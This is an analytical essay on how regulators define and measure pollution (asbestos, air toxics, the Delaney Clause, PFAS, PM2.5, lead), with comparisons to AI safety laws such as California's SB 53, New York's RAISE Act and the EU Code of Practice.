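Demolition releases asbestos fibres in a cloud of dust around a site that exists for only a few weeks. There is no chimney to put an instrument in. EPA proposed in 1971 to ban all visible asbestos emissions during demolition, but the industry persuaded it that nobody could take down a large building without making some dust. The final rule of 1973 instead required wreckers to follow specific procedures, such as wetting asbestos insulation before demolition began.

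Federal prosecutors charged the Adamo Wrecking Company with breaking this rule at a building in Detroit. Knowingly violating an "emission standard" under the Clean Air Act was punishable by a fine of up to $25,000 a day, up to a year in prison, or both, and the maximum penalties doubled for a repeat conviction. Officials did not have to warn a company first. A company that thought an emission standard was invalid generally had to challenge it in one particular court within 30 days of its publication. Adamo had missed that deadline, so it argued that a rule about wetting was not an emission standard.

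The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978). Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, pointed out that the Act required EPA to set each standard "at the level" that protected health with an ample margin of safety, which suggests a quantity. The Act also referred separately to the techniques for reaching such a level. Because the penalties were unusually harsh, Rehnquist inferred that Congress had a particular type of rule in mind. He also noted that courts resolve ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

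Congress had amended the Act in 1977 to let EPA issue a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" where it was not feasible to prescribe or enforce an emission standard. Rehnquist treated this as further evidence that the two kinds of standard were different. In dissent, Justice Stevens replied that EPA had not set a numerical limit because asbestos emissions "cannot be measured numerically". If Congress had ordered EPA to regulate asbestos and also forbidden any rule without a numerical limit, he wrote, it had "commanded an impossible task".

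Stevens had the better practical argument, but the majority was right to worry about imprisoning people for breaking a kind of rule that Congress had not clearly authorized. The 1977 amendment largely settled the question by giving EPA the authority to issue such rules.

EPA took longer to repair the old rules. It reissued many of them in June 1978 and the rest only in April 1984, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Amendments to Asbestos Standard* (1984). Workers had to keep removed asbestos wet until they collected it for disposal. They could not throw it to the ground, and from heights above 50 feet they generally had to send it down in dust-tight chutes or containers. An inspector can prove a breach by finding dry asbestos on the floor or no chute on the scaffold.

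The inspector still doesn't learn how many fibres anyone breathed. One person who commented on the 1984 rules objected that asbestos is dangerous even when the dust is invisible. The same commenter opposed an exemption that allowed work without wetting in freezing weather, since wetting can reduce dust tenfold. The exemption made winter work easier, but cold does not make asbestos safer. EPA deferred both objections to a later review.

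### Hazardous air pollutants before and after 1990

Asbestos was one of only eight hazardous air pollutants that EPA listed between 1970 and 1990, and the agency issued standards for seven of them. In most of these cases, deciding what amount was safe was a bigger obstacle than measuring emissions.

The 1970 law required a standard that protected public health with an ample margin of safety. Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) explain in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* that EPA generally assumed a carcinogen had no safe dose unless there was strong evidence of one, so only a limit of zero was strictly safe. A zero limit could have shut down major industries, and the law did not expressly allow EPA to consider cost. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had about six months to propose a standard and six more to finish it. EPA responded by delaying listings and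 commissioning increasingly elaborate studies to prepare for lawsuits.

In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, a federal appeals court told EPA to first decide what risk was acceptable, looking only at health. EPA could then consider cost and technology when choosing how much further to go for an ample margin of safety. The court left "acceptable" undefined. When EPA next regulated benzene, it presumed that the most exposed person should face a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, point out that this person was largely imaginary, because EPA's models typically assumed someone who stayed next to the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years.

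Congress gave up on this approach in 1990. It wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the law and told EPA to base the first round of limits on what the best plants already achieved. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent in their category. In a category with fewer than 30 plants, EPA uses the best five. A new plant must match the best similar plant in operation.

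Suppose 50 plants make the same product, and the best 12 percent, six plants, capture 99, 98, 98, 97, 96 and 94 percent of a pollutant. Their average is 97 percent, so every existing plant must capture at least that much, and a new one must capture 99. EPA can demand more after considering costs, but not less. To prove a breach, an inspector compares a plant's emissions with its limit. If measuring emissions isn't feasible, EPA can require certain equipment or work practices instead.

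Regulators can derive such a limit without calculating a safe dose, but the limit depends on how well the leading plants perform. If even the leaders pollute heavily, the minimum can be lenient, and a large plant may still put its neighbours at risk under strict controls. Congress therefore required EPA to review the remaining risk in each category within eight years of setting its technology standard. If the most exposed person still faced a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA had to issue a further standard that provided an ample margin of safety. EPA would then again have to decide what was safe, but plants would already have made the achievable reductions.

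Regulation sped up but fell well behind the timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* reported in July 2002 that EPA had finished standards for 87 source categories. The law had required standards for every category by November 2000, and 46 were still missing. The reviews of remaining risk were also late, and EPA's scientific advisers had questioned the methods and data.

These figures are counts of rules, and the number of cancers those rules prevented is much harder to estimate. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* gives two estimates of annual cancer deaths from toxic air pollutants before the reform, 1,000 to 3,000 and 300 to 1,500. If the baseline is that uncertain, a real reduction of several hundred deaths could go undetected.

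### When the instrument sets the limit

A legislator who distrusts risk estimates can require that none of a substance be present. But an inspector can only confirm that the amount is below the detection limit, so the rule becomes stricter whenever chemists build a more sensitive instrument.

The best-known example is the Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Chemists at the time usually measured residues in parts per million. Later chemists could detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion, and they found traces of substances in food that had once passed as free of them.

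In 1962 Congress made the dependence on instruments explicit by allowing farmers to give animals cancer-causing drugs if approved test methods found no residue in the meat. Cattle farmers were using one such drug, the synthetic hormone DES, to speed up growth. In the early 1970s more sensitive methods detected traces of DES in beef liver, although farmers had not begun using more of it. After years of litigation, the FDA banned its use in cattle in 1979.

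The clause also banned substances whose estimated risks were tiny. FDA tried in the 1980s to approve a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the version of the clause covering colour additives allowed no exception for trivial risks. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and instead required "reasonable certainty" that they will cause no harm. The rest of the clause remains in force. FDA relied on it in January 2025 to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats by a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in humans.

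The drinking water limits for PFOA and PFOS, two of the forever chemicals, also depend on what instruments can measure. In 2024 EPA set the health goal for both at zero and the enforceable limit at 4.0 parts per trillion. This was roughly the lowest concentration it thought laboratories across the country could measure reliably, though a good laboratory can detect less. In 2022 EPA had published a provisional health advisory for PFOA of 0.004 parts per trillion, a thousandth of the later limit. No routine test could have shown whether a water system met it.

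EPA announced in May 2025 that it would keep both limits but planned to give water systems two more years, until 2031, to comply. A limit of 4.0 stays at 4.0 until EPA writes a new rule, even if instruments improve, whereas a ban on anything detectable would become stricter. The agency must review its drinking water rules at least every six years, and the U.S. Code requires any revision to protect health at least as well as the rule it replaces.

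A breach of the Delaney Clause or the PFAS limits is easy to prove, but it is hard to know how much harm the breach implies. A PFAS reading of 5 parts per trillion is over the limit, but the limit was chosen largely because laboratories could check it. A ban on AI models with any detectable dangerous ability would have the same problem. It would tighten as testers got better at eliciting that ability, even if the models stayed the same.

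### Making firms plan

A regulator who writes a chlorine table or a rule about wet asbestos already knows what good practice looks like. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, consider what to do when the regulator doesn't know. They divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing outputs. A technology rule applies to the acting, a performance limit to the outputs, and management-based regulation to the planning. Under management-based regulation, the firm has to study its own hazards and write procedures for controlling them, and it usually has to follow those procedures.

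According to Coglianese and Lazer, the government can set a performance limit if it can cheaply measure the harmful output or a proxy that tracks it closely. It can also limit outputs that it can calculate from inputs, such as the carbon dioxide from the fuel a plant burns. (Training compute would qualify only if it predicted harm anywhere near as well as fuel predicts carbon dioxide.) If firms are alike and their technology changes slowly, the government can prescribe the technology. The case for regulating plans is strongest when outputs are hard to measure and firms are varied or changing fast.

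The argument for planning rules relies on firms knowing more about their operations than the government does. But a firm that knows how to reduce a risk may have little reason to pay for it, which is why Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of these rules "just potential". In their three cases, governments dealt with this problem in different ways.

Meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which detect bacteria poorly. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry companies to list the hazards at each stage of processing and identify the points where they could control them. A company sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how to monitor it and what to do when something goes wrong. The department doesn't approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the records and take their own samples.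 A company breaks the rule if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

OSHA's 1992 rule on hazardous chemicals followed the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where an accident at a chemical plant killed more than 2,000 people. The rule requires firms to work out what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their own compliance every three years. Massachusetts required less of firms that used toxic chemicals. They had to write plans for using less and have a state-authorized planner certify each plan, but they didn't have to show the plans to the public. Officials could prove that a plan was missing or inadequate, but a firm that failed to carry out a good plan broke no rule.

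### Did the planning laws work?

Fourteen US states adopted planning laws of roughly this kind for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. After a law took effect, plants subject to it reduced their reported releases by around 30 percent relative to the others, but the difference faded after about six years.

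This is encouraging, especially as some of the laws didn't require plants to follow their plans. Managers who had to trace chemicals through a plant plausibly noticed waste that was cheap to eliminate. That would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can eliminate the same waste only once.

However, states choose whether to pass such laws, and those that did may have been putting other pressure on polluters in the same years. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar programmes, notes that closer monitoring by regulators could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether officials can verify the reports. A pound of one chemical may do far more damage than a pound of another, so a fall in pounds released is only a proxy for a fall in harm.

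In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge that management-based strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to produce results large or reliable enough to become the main means of environmental protection. In the US, these strategies have mostly added to emission limits that were already in force.

### Plans, disclosures and audits in AI law

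The new laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to plan. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above a compute threshold and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. It must also cover the risks of models the company uses only internally.

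Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment before releasing a new model and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use and report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require an independent audit, although an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required one.

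New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to assess developers, and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists New York and Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 has inspired.

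The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to writing a framework, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, and sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Act, the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it, much as the meat inspector can take samples.

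A California official can prove a breach without showing that a model is dangerous. The official can show that the company published no framework, left out a required part, didn't run a test it had promised, or made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law does protect reasonable statements made in good faith. California's law is stronger than the Massachusetts law because it requires AI developers to follow their plans and let the public read them.

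Developers write these promises themselves, so they can make them hard to check. If a company commits to pausing a release when a model passes a specified test of biological knowledge, an outsider with access to the results can check whether it paused. If the company commits only to "appropriate" safeguards, almost anything it does will comply. A firm worried about penalties therefore has a reason to be vague. Water companies don't have this option, because EPA writes the chlorine table.

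### What would prove that a plan worked?

An official can show that a company followed its plan and still not know whether the plan reduced any risk. A study like Bennear's may eventually settle that question for everyday harms, if enough developers are subject to different rules and someone counts the harm consistently, but almost certainly not for catastrophes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent a year without safety plans and 1 percent with them. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 82 percent if the plans had no effect and 90 percent if they halved the risk. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the plans had worked.

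Testing the parts of a plan separately is more promising. If a company relies on a filter to stop its model from helping with a biological weapon, outsiders can try to get past the filter and record how often they succeed. If it relies on staff to stop a dangerous release, outsiders can look at what happened the last time a test went badly. The chlorine table was built from evidence about one component, and it was useful long before anyone could count infections at the tap. But chlorine works the same way at every plant, whereas attackers look for ways around a filter. Safeguards therefore need repeated testing, even after a good result, and that result may not apply to the next model.

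In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI should be governed by management-based regulation, which requires companies to assess and manage their risks continually, under active human oversight. They think AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails on a road. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which allows some movement but needs someone to hold it.

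AI meets the conditions in the 2003 article reasonably well, since its harms are hard to measure and its uses are extremely varied. The companies that SB 53 regulates most heavily meet them less well, because there are only a few of them and they build broadly similar models by similar methods. The case for letting these companies write their own plans must therefore rest mainly on how fast the technology changes and how much more they know about it than officials do.

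Critics of this style of regulation doubt that anyone will hold companies to the plans they write. The legal scholar Ari Waldman, in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), argues that technology companies turned privacy law into assessments, audits and paper trails that looked like compliance and did little for users. AI safety plans could go the same way, particularly if the officials who read them lack the expertise to challenge them. Weak incentives are another concern. A meat company that poisons its customers will soon lose them, so it has some reason of its own to follow its safety plan, but an AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it gains by releasing its model before its competitors do.

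Some of this criticism is compatible with the case for SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. A government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if it waits, so California lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose their reasoning. The report says the state still needs to get better at evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On this view, the level of detail in the published frameworks matters a great deal, because outsiders can find mistakes in a risk assessment only if it contains enough to check.

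## How is an environmental indicator built, and who disputes it?

Lead is a single element, so chemists agree on what they are measuring. Airborne particles include soot, soil, sea salt, pollen and droplets of acid, so EPA had to decide which ones to count, and how, before it could limit them. It currently uses PM2.5, the mass of fine particles in a cubic metre of air. People chose every part of this measure, and others have challenged several of those choices in court. PM2.5 is therefore a fairer comparison than lead for the indicators now proposed for AI.

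### What counts as the pollutant

The US started with a very broad definition of particulate pollution. In 1971 EPA limited total suspended particulates (TSP), which in practice meant whatever its standard sampler collected. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *The Particulate Matter Standard* says the sampler collected particles up to 45 micrometres across, a little over half the width of a human hair.

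Large particles dominate the weight that TSP measures, because a particle's mass grows with the cube of its diameter. One grain 40 micrometres across weighs as much as 4,096 grains of 2.5 micrometres made of the same material. A little windblown soil could therefore produce a high reading, even though the nose and throat trap most grains of that size. Smaller grains travel down into the lungs. Based on this evidence about where particles end up in the body, EPA's *Revisions to the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (1987) replaced TSP with PM10, which covers particles about 10 micrometres across or smaller.

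The new definition changed which places were officially polluted. Suppose a farming town's air averaged 80 micrograms of TSP per cubic metre over a year, of which 35 were PM10. The town would have exceeded the old annual limit of 75 for TSP but met the new limit of 50 for PM10, with no change in its air. A smoky city with 70 micrograms of TSP, of which 55 were PM10, would have met the old limit but exceeded the new one.

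EPA still measures airborne lead in total suspended particles (TSP) because children swallow lead dust that has settled on floors and soil. Large particles therefore matter for lead even if nobody inhales them deeply, so the right size cut-off depends on how the pollutant causes harm.

Studies of death rates led to the next change. From the 1970s, Harvard researchers followed about 8,000 adults in six US cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the dirtiest city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. Death rates correlated more closely with fine particles than with total dust. A second team studied about 295,000 American Cancer Society volunteers in 50 metropolitan areas and found that the death rate was 17 percent higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the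 least.

EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (1997) added limits for PM2.5, particles about 2.5 micrometres across or smaller. Most of these come from burning fuel or form in the air from gases such as sulphur dioxide. EPA cited hundreds of peer-reviewed studies for the decision. It kept limits on PM10 because coarser particles can also reach the airways.

PM2.5 still doesn't distinguish particles by what they are made of, so ten micrograms of diesel soot count the same as ten micrograms of sea salt. In the mid-2010s EPA judged the evidence too weak to single out particular components as more harmful, or to rule any out, and it reached much the same conclusion in its 2019 review of the science. This is defensible for a regulator, because leaving out a component requires confidence that it is harmless. But a company gets equal credit for removing a ton of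 any component, even if some do far less damage.

The smallest particles also add very little to a measurement by mass. One particle 2.5 micrometres across weighs as much as 15,625 particles 0.1 micrometres across. If harm to the lungs depends more on the number of particles than on their mass, PM2.5 is a poor guide to that harm.

### The instrument, the average and the place

PM2.5 is defined only by the method used to measure it. EPA's reference sampler draws in 16.67 litres of air a minute for 24 hours, or 24 cubic metres in total. Its inlet removes most particles larger than 2.5 micrometres, and a filter collects the rest. Laboratory staff weigh the filter before and after sampling, at a set temperature and humidity. At a concentration of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, the filter gains 216 micrograms, about as much as a few grains of table salt.

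Some particles, such as ammonium nitrate, partly evaporate from the filter before anyone weighs it. There is no reference sample of true PM2.5 to test the sampler against, so EPA defines accuracy as agreement with its own reference method. This seemingly circular definition does less damage than one might expect, because researchers who link PM2.5 to deaths have mostly used similar filters, and an error that stays the same in their data and the regulator's largely cancels out. Changing instruments partway through would do more damage because the error might not stay the same.

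Officials next average each monitoring site's readings over a year, then average three years together. To pass the annual test, a site's three-year average must be no more than 9.0, according to a chart from the State of Indiana (2025). A site with annual averages of 7.0, 8.0 and 12.0 passes, although its latest year was well over. The limit for a single day is 35, but it applies to the 98th percentile of the year's readings, again averaged over three years. At a site with a reading every day, the seven worst days of each year don't count toward the daily limit.

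A long average suits a harm that builds up over years, and it stops one odd summer from forcing a state to rewrite its plans, but it is less suitable for a week of thick wildfire smoke. The kind of average can also matter. The 1971 annual limit of 75 used a geometric mean, which multiplies n readings together and takes the nth root. For readings of 40, 40 and 200, the ordinary mean is 93, which is above that limit, and the geometric mean is 68, which is below it.

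The limit also applies only where there is a monitor, and most US counties have none for PM2.5. A monitor's reading depends heavily on its position, because air beside a motorway is dirtier than air in a park a mile away. In 1997 EPA allowed officials to average readings from several monitors across an area in some circumstances. It ended this in 2012 because low readings in a clean suburb could offset high readings in a dirty neighbourhood. In 2024 EPA changed the monitoring network to better cover communities overburdened by pollution.

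### From readings to a limit

To connect PM2.5 with health, researchers estimate how much the death rate rises with concentration. If an extra 10 micrograms per cubic metre goes with 8 percent more deaths, one extra microgram goes with about 0.77 percent more, since 1.08^(1/10) is roughly 1.0077. In a city where 10,000 adults die each year, cutting PM2.5 by one microgram would then prevent about 77 deaths a year. No one could identify those 77 people, so the estimate is only as reliable as the studies behind it.

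Industry groups wanted the raw data from the six-city study. Harvard refused to release it publicly because the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Instead it gave access to an independent team chosen by the Health Effects Institute, a research body that EPA and the car industry fund jointly. In 2000 the team reported results very close to the originals, with a gap in death rates between the dirtiest and cleanest cities of 28 percent instead of 26. The team showed that the Harvard group had not produced the result by mishandling its data, though it could not remove every doubt about a study that compares cities.

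A regulator still has to choose a limit from the curve, and no point on it is an obvious choice. According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, nearly all the experts consulted in EPA's reviews have supported a straight-line relation with no safe threshold. The law requires EPA to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency cannot consider cost when it sets the limit, according to EPA's *History of PM Standards*. EPA had the same problem with airborne carcinogens, for which only a limit of zero was strictly safe. It avoids the problem here by setting the limit where it has the most confidence in the evidence, which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever runs the agency.

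EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* records the changes. The main health-based limits, in micrograms per cubic metre, have been:

| Year | Indicator | Daily limit | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | TSP | 260 | 75 |
| 1987 | PM10 | 150 | 50 |
| 1997 | PM2.5 | 65 | 15 |
| 2006 | PM2.5 | 35 | 15 |
| 2012 | PM2.5 | 35 | 12 |
| 2024 | PM2.5 | 35 | 9 |

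The limit has fallen since 1997 partly because the science improved, as researchers were able to study larger groups and more people breathing fairly clean air. But EPA's leaders looked at much of the same evidence in 2020 and kept the limit at 12. Their successors reconsidered and lowered it to 9.0 (EPA, 2024).

After the agency changed leadership again, it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own new limit, which was three micrograms per cubic meter lower than the old one. It argued that its previous leaders had exceeded their authority and should have considered the cost to businesses. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*, 2026). The next month, a federal court in California ordered EPA to identify the areas that violate the limit by February 6, 2027, a year after the original deadline (Center for Biological Diversity,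 *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). In August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*, 2026).

### The same air in two categories

Few people read concentrations. They look at the Air Quality Index, a number with a colour that appears in weather apps. EPA divides PM2.5 concentrations into bands, gives each band a range of index values, and interpolates within the band:

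index = (I_high − I_low) ÷ (C_high − C_low) × (C − C_low) + I_low

Here C is the measured concentration, C_low and C_high are the ends of the band it falls in, and I_low and I_high are the index values at those ends.

Take a day when the air holds 10.0 micrograms per cubic metre. Before May 2024 the "Good" band ran from 0.0 to 12.0, with index values from 0 to 50:

(50 − 0) ÷ (12.0 − 0.0) × (10.0 − 0.0) + 0 = 41.7, which rounds to 42

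The "Good" band now stops at 9.0. The next band, "Moderate", runs from 9.1 to 35.4, with index values from 51 to 100:

(100 − 51) ÷ (35.4 − 9.1) × (10.0 − 9.1) + 51 = 52.7, which rounds to 53

Air with the same level of particulate pollution could be rated green in April 2024 and yellow today because the legal limit changed. EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) explains that the agency moved the boundary between the two bands to match the new annual standard. EPA kept the same pollutant definition, instrument and averaging time. It also warned the public to expect more yellow days, and explained that this would not mean the air was getting worse.

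This boundary is slightly odd because it applies an annual limit, which concerns what people breathe over years, to a single day. A day at 10 micrograms is mostly a problem if many other days are like it. EPA changed the upper bands for a different reason, citing health evidence, and a smoky day at 140 micrograms moved from "Unhealthy" to "Very Unhealthy" as a result.

If a city tracks air quality by counting "Good" days, its air will appear to have got worse in 2024 unless someone recalculates the earlier years by the same standard. The recalculation is easy, but it requires the recorded concentrations, not just the colour categories.

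### Kehoe, Patterson and the natural level of lead

Blood lead is much simpler to define than PM2.5, but for decades scientists disagreed about how much was normal. Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive for gasoline. His laboratory depended on industry money and produced much of the data on lead in people. In 1925, after several workers at additive plants had died of lead poisoning, Kehoe argued that nobody should restrict leaded gasoline without hard evidence that it harmed the public. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe’s Paradigm of ‘‘Show Me the Data’’*, credits this position with starting a system in which the lead industry voluntarily regulated itself.

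Kehoe claimed that lead was a natural part of the human body. People took some in with their food and excreted about as much, and he believed it did them no harm as long as their blood level stayed below roughly 80 micrograms per decilitre. He had found lead in people who never worked with it. Critics objected that this comparison group was itself contaminated, so he went to a village outside Mexico City and tested the residents, their soil, food and tableware. He found lead in all of them and took this as proof that it was normal.

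The argument was partly correct, since lead occurs naturally in rocks and soil. Kehoe later cited an average of about 16 parts per million in surface soil. But the villagers ate from dishes that contained lead, so they too were a contaminated comparison group. Testing more villages would not have helped unless one of them had no exposure to lead.

Clair Patterson came to the question as a Caltech geochemist who had used lead isotopes to work out that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. This required measuring tiny amounts of lead, but lead from dust, glassware and chemicals kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He could then distinguish a very low level of lead in a sample from contamination, which Kehoe's group had no way to do.

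In 1965 Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. He used the amounts of lead in uncontaminated rock, soil and water to estimate that the average American carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before they began smelting it. This estimate depended on a chain of assumptions, so he looked for direct evidence in Greenland, where buried snow preserves a record of the air it fell through. Old ice provided an uncontaminated comparison that no living population could. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in the ice had risen more than 200-fold since about 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

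Patterson also showed how wrong other laboratories' measurements could be. In 1980 he and Dorothy Settle reported that fresh tuna contained roughly a thousandth of the lead that a government laboratory had found in it. Scientists using contaminated equipment would measure lead from their own laboratories and conclude that it was everywhere.

None of this proved that ordinary levels of lead did harm. Even a hundredfold increase might have been harmless, and Kehoe's defenders could still demand evidence of illness. That evidence came from studies of children. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of children who had no symptoms of poisoning, and found that those with high levels scored about four points lower on IQ tests. Critics attacked the study's statistics and later accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators cleared him, and later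 studies that followed children from infancy supported the finding.

The blood lead level at which US health authorities called for action fell as this work accumulated. For children it was 60 micrograms per decilitre in the 1960s, 40 from 1970, 30 from 1975, 25 from 1985 and 10 from 1991. Nearly nine in ten young American children in the late 1970s had levels above the 1991 threshold. In 2012 CDC replaced the action level with its percentile-based reference value, which was 5 at first and has been 3.5 since 2021. That value falls as children's blood lead levels fall, even if scientists learn nothing new about the harm.

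For about forty years, hardly anyone could check Kehoe's claim independently, because the work took specialized skills and money, and the industry funded most of it. Patterson had learned the skills while dating rocks, so the lead companies had no say in whether he acquired them, though the oil industry withdrew its funding after he published. An AI developer has some of Kehoe's advantage when nobody else can test its unreleased models.

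### The monitor at the Beijing embassy

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a PM2.5 monitor and began posting its readings on Twitter every hour. The Chinese government published its own figures, which often looked much better. Pollution Solutions' *Air Clean Up* reports that the embassy's readings directly contradicted the official figures and that the government at first called the monitors "illegal".

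The contradiction was real, but much of it came from the choices behind each number. China's official index at the time covered PM10 and two gases but not PM2.5. It was a daily figure averaged over monitoring stations around the city, whereas the embassy reported hourly readings from one site. The two governments also drew their categories differently. A day with 60 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre was "good" under the index China adopted in 2012 but "unhealthy" under the US index of the same year, so the same measurement could produce opposite messages even if both sides reported it honestly.

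There was also reason to doubt the official readings, because some local officials manipulated them. The embassy could not have proved this by itself, since one monitor is weak evidence about a city of some 20 million people and a PM2.5 reading cannot be used to disprove a PM10 reading. The embassy did give residents an hourly figure for the particles that matter most to health, from a source their government didn't control.

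In 2012 a Chinese minister publicly told foreign embassies to stop publishing air readings. By then Beijing had begun publishing its own hourly PM2.5 data, and China added PM2.5 to its national air standards that year. By early 2013, 74 cities were reporting it in real time. Residents and Chinese scientists had also been pressing for this, so the embassy's readings were not the only reason for the change. A later comparison of foreign and Chinese PM2.5 readings in five Chinese cities found that they mostly agreed, which suggests that the choice of indicator had been a large part of the dispute.

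Other US embassies copied the one in Beijing, and more than 50 cities got monitors in different years. *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) used these differences in timing to compare the change in PM2.5 in each city after its monitor arrived with the change over the same period in cities without one. Few of these places had reliable earlier ground measurements, so the study relied on satellite estimates. PM2.5 fell by about 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in the cities with monitors, relative to the others.

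The University of Queensland (2022) reported that the improvement in air quality in the median city was worth A$171 million a year in health benefits. The State Department also saved money, because it pays diplomats extra for living in polluted cities. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Schoenberger quotes Burke, a researcher not involved in the study, who presumes that publicity about the bad air pushed local officials to act.

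That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. A monitor doesn't remove particles, so any effect has to come from people responding to it. The State Department did not choose cities at random. If it tended to install monitors where the public was already worried, the air might have improved anyway. The staggered dates make this less likely, since worry would have had to rise in each city around the time its monitor was installed.

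The State Department stopped publishing its embassies' air-quality readings in March 2025, citing a shortage of funds. This probably makes little difference in cities with a good official network, but where the embassy had the only trustworthy monitor, residents lost their means of checking what officials told them.

### Putting a money value on cleaner air

The latest dispute in the US is over a number further along the chain, the dollar value of preventing deaths. For decades EPA has estimated how many deaths an air rule would prevent and multiplied that number by the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In an example from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, 100,000 people will pay an average of $10 each to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they will pay $1 million to prevent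 one expected death.

EPA uses a much higher value. Its *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) estimated that lowering the limit to 9.0 would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion. That is about $10 million per death, so the prevented deaths account for nearly all of the estimated net benefits. EPA couldn't legally base the limit on this estimate, because the law bars it from considering cost, but the estimate was prominent in the agency's public case for the rule.

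In January 2026 EPA stopped estimating the dollar value of the health benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone, announcing the change in an economic analysis of new rules for gas turbines. EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public a "false sense of precision", and that the uncertainty had grown as the air got cleaner. It objected in particular to a shortcut that assigns an average health benefit to each ton of pollution. It also questioned whether to count benefits in places that already meet the legal limit. The agency will still count tons of emissions, but it won't put a dollar value on the benefits until it has more confidence in its models.

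EPA is right that a national average hides where pollution does the most harm. A ton released upwind of Chicago does far more damage than a ton released in an empty part of Montana. But the obvious remedy is to model where the pollution goes, or to give a wide range. According to Resources for the Future, EPA had been publishing ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and several panels of outside scientists had reviewed its methods. The institute also points out that EPA kept its cost estimates, which are uncertain too, and included only six lines on how wrong they might be.

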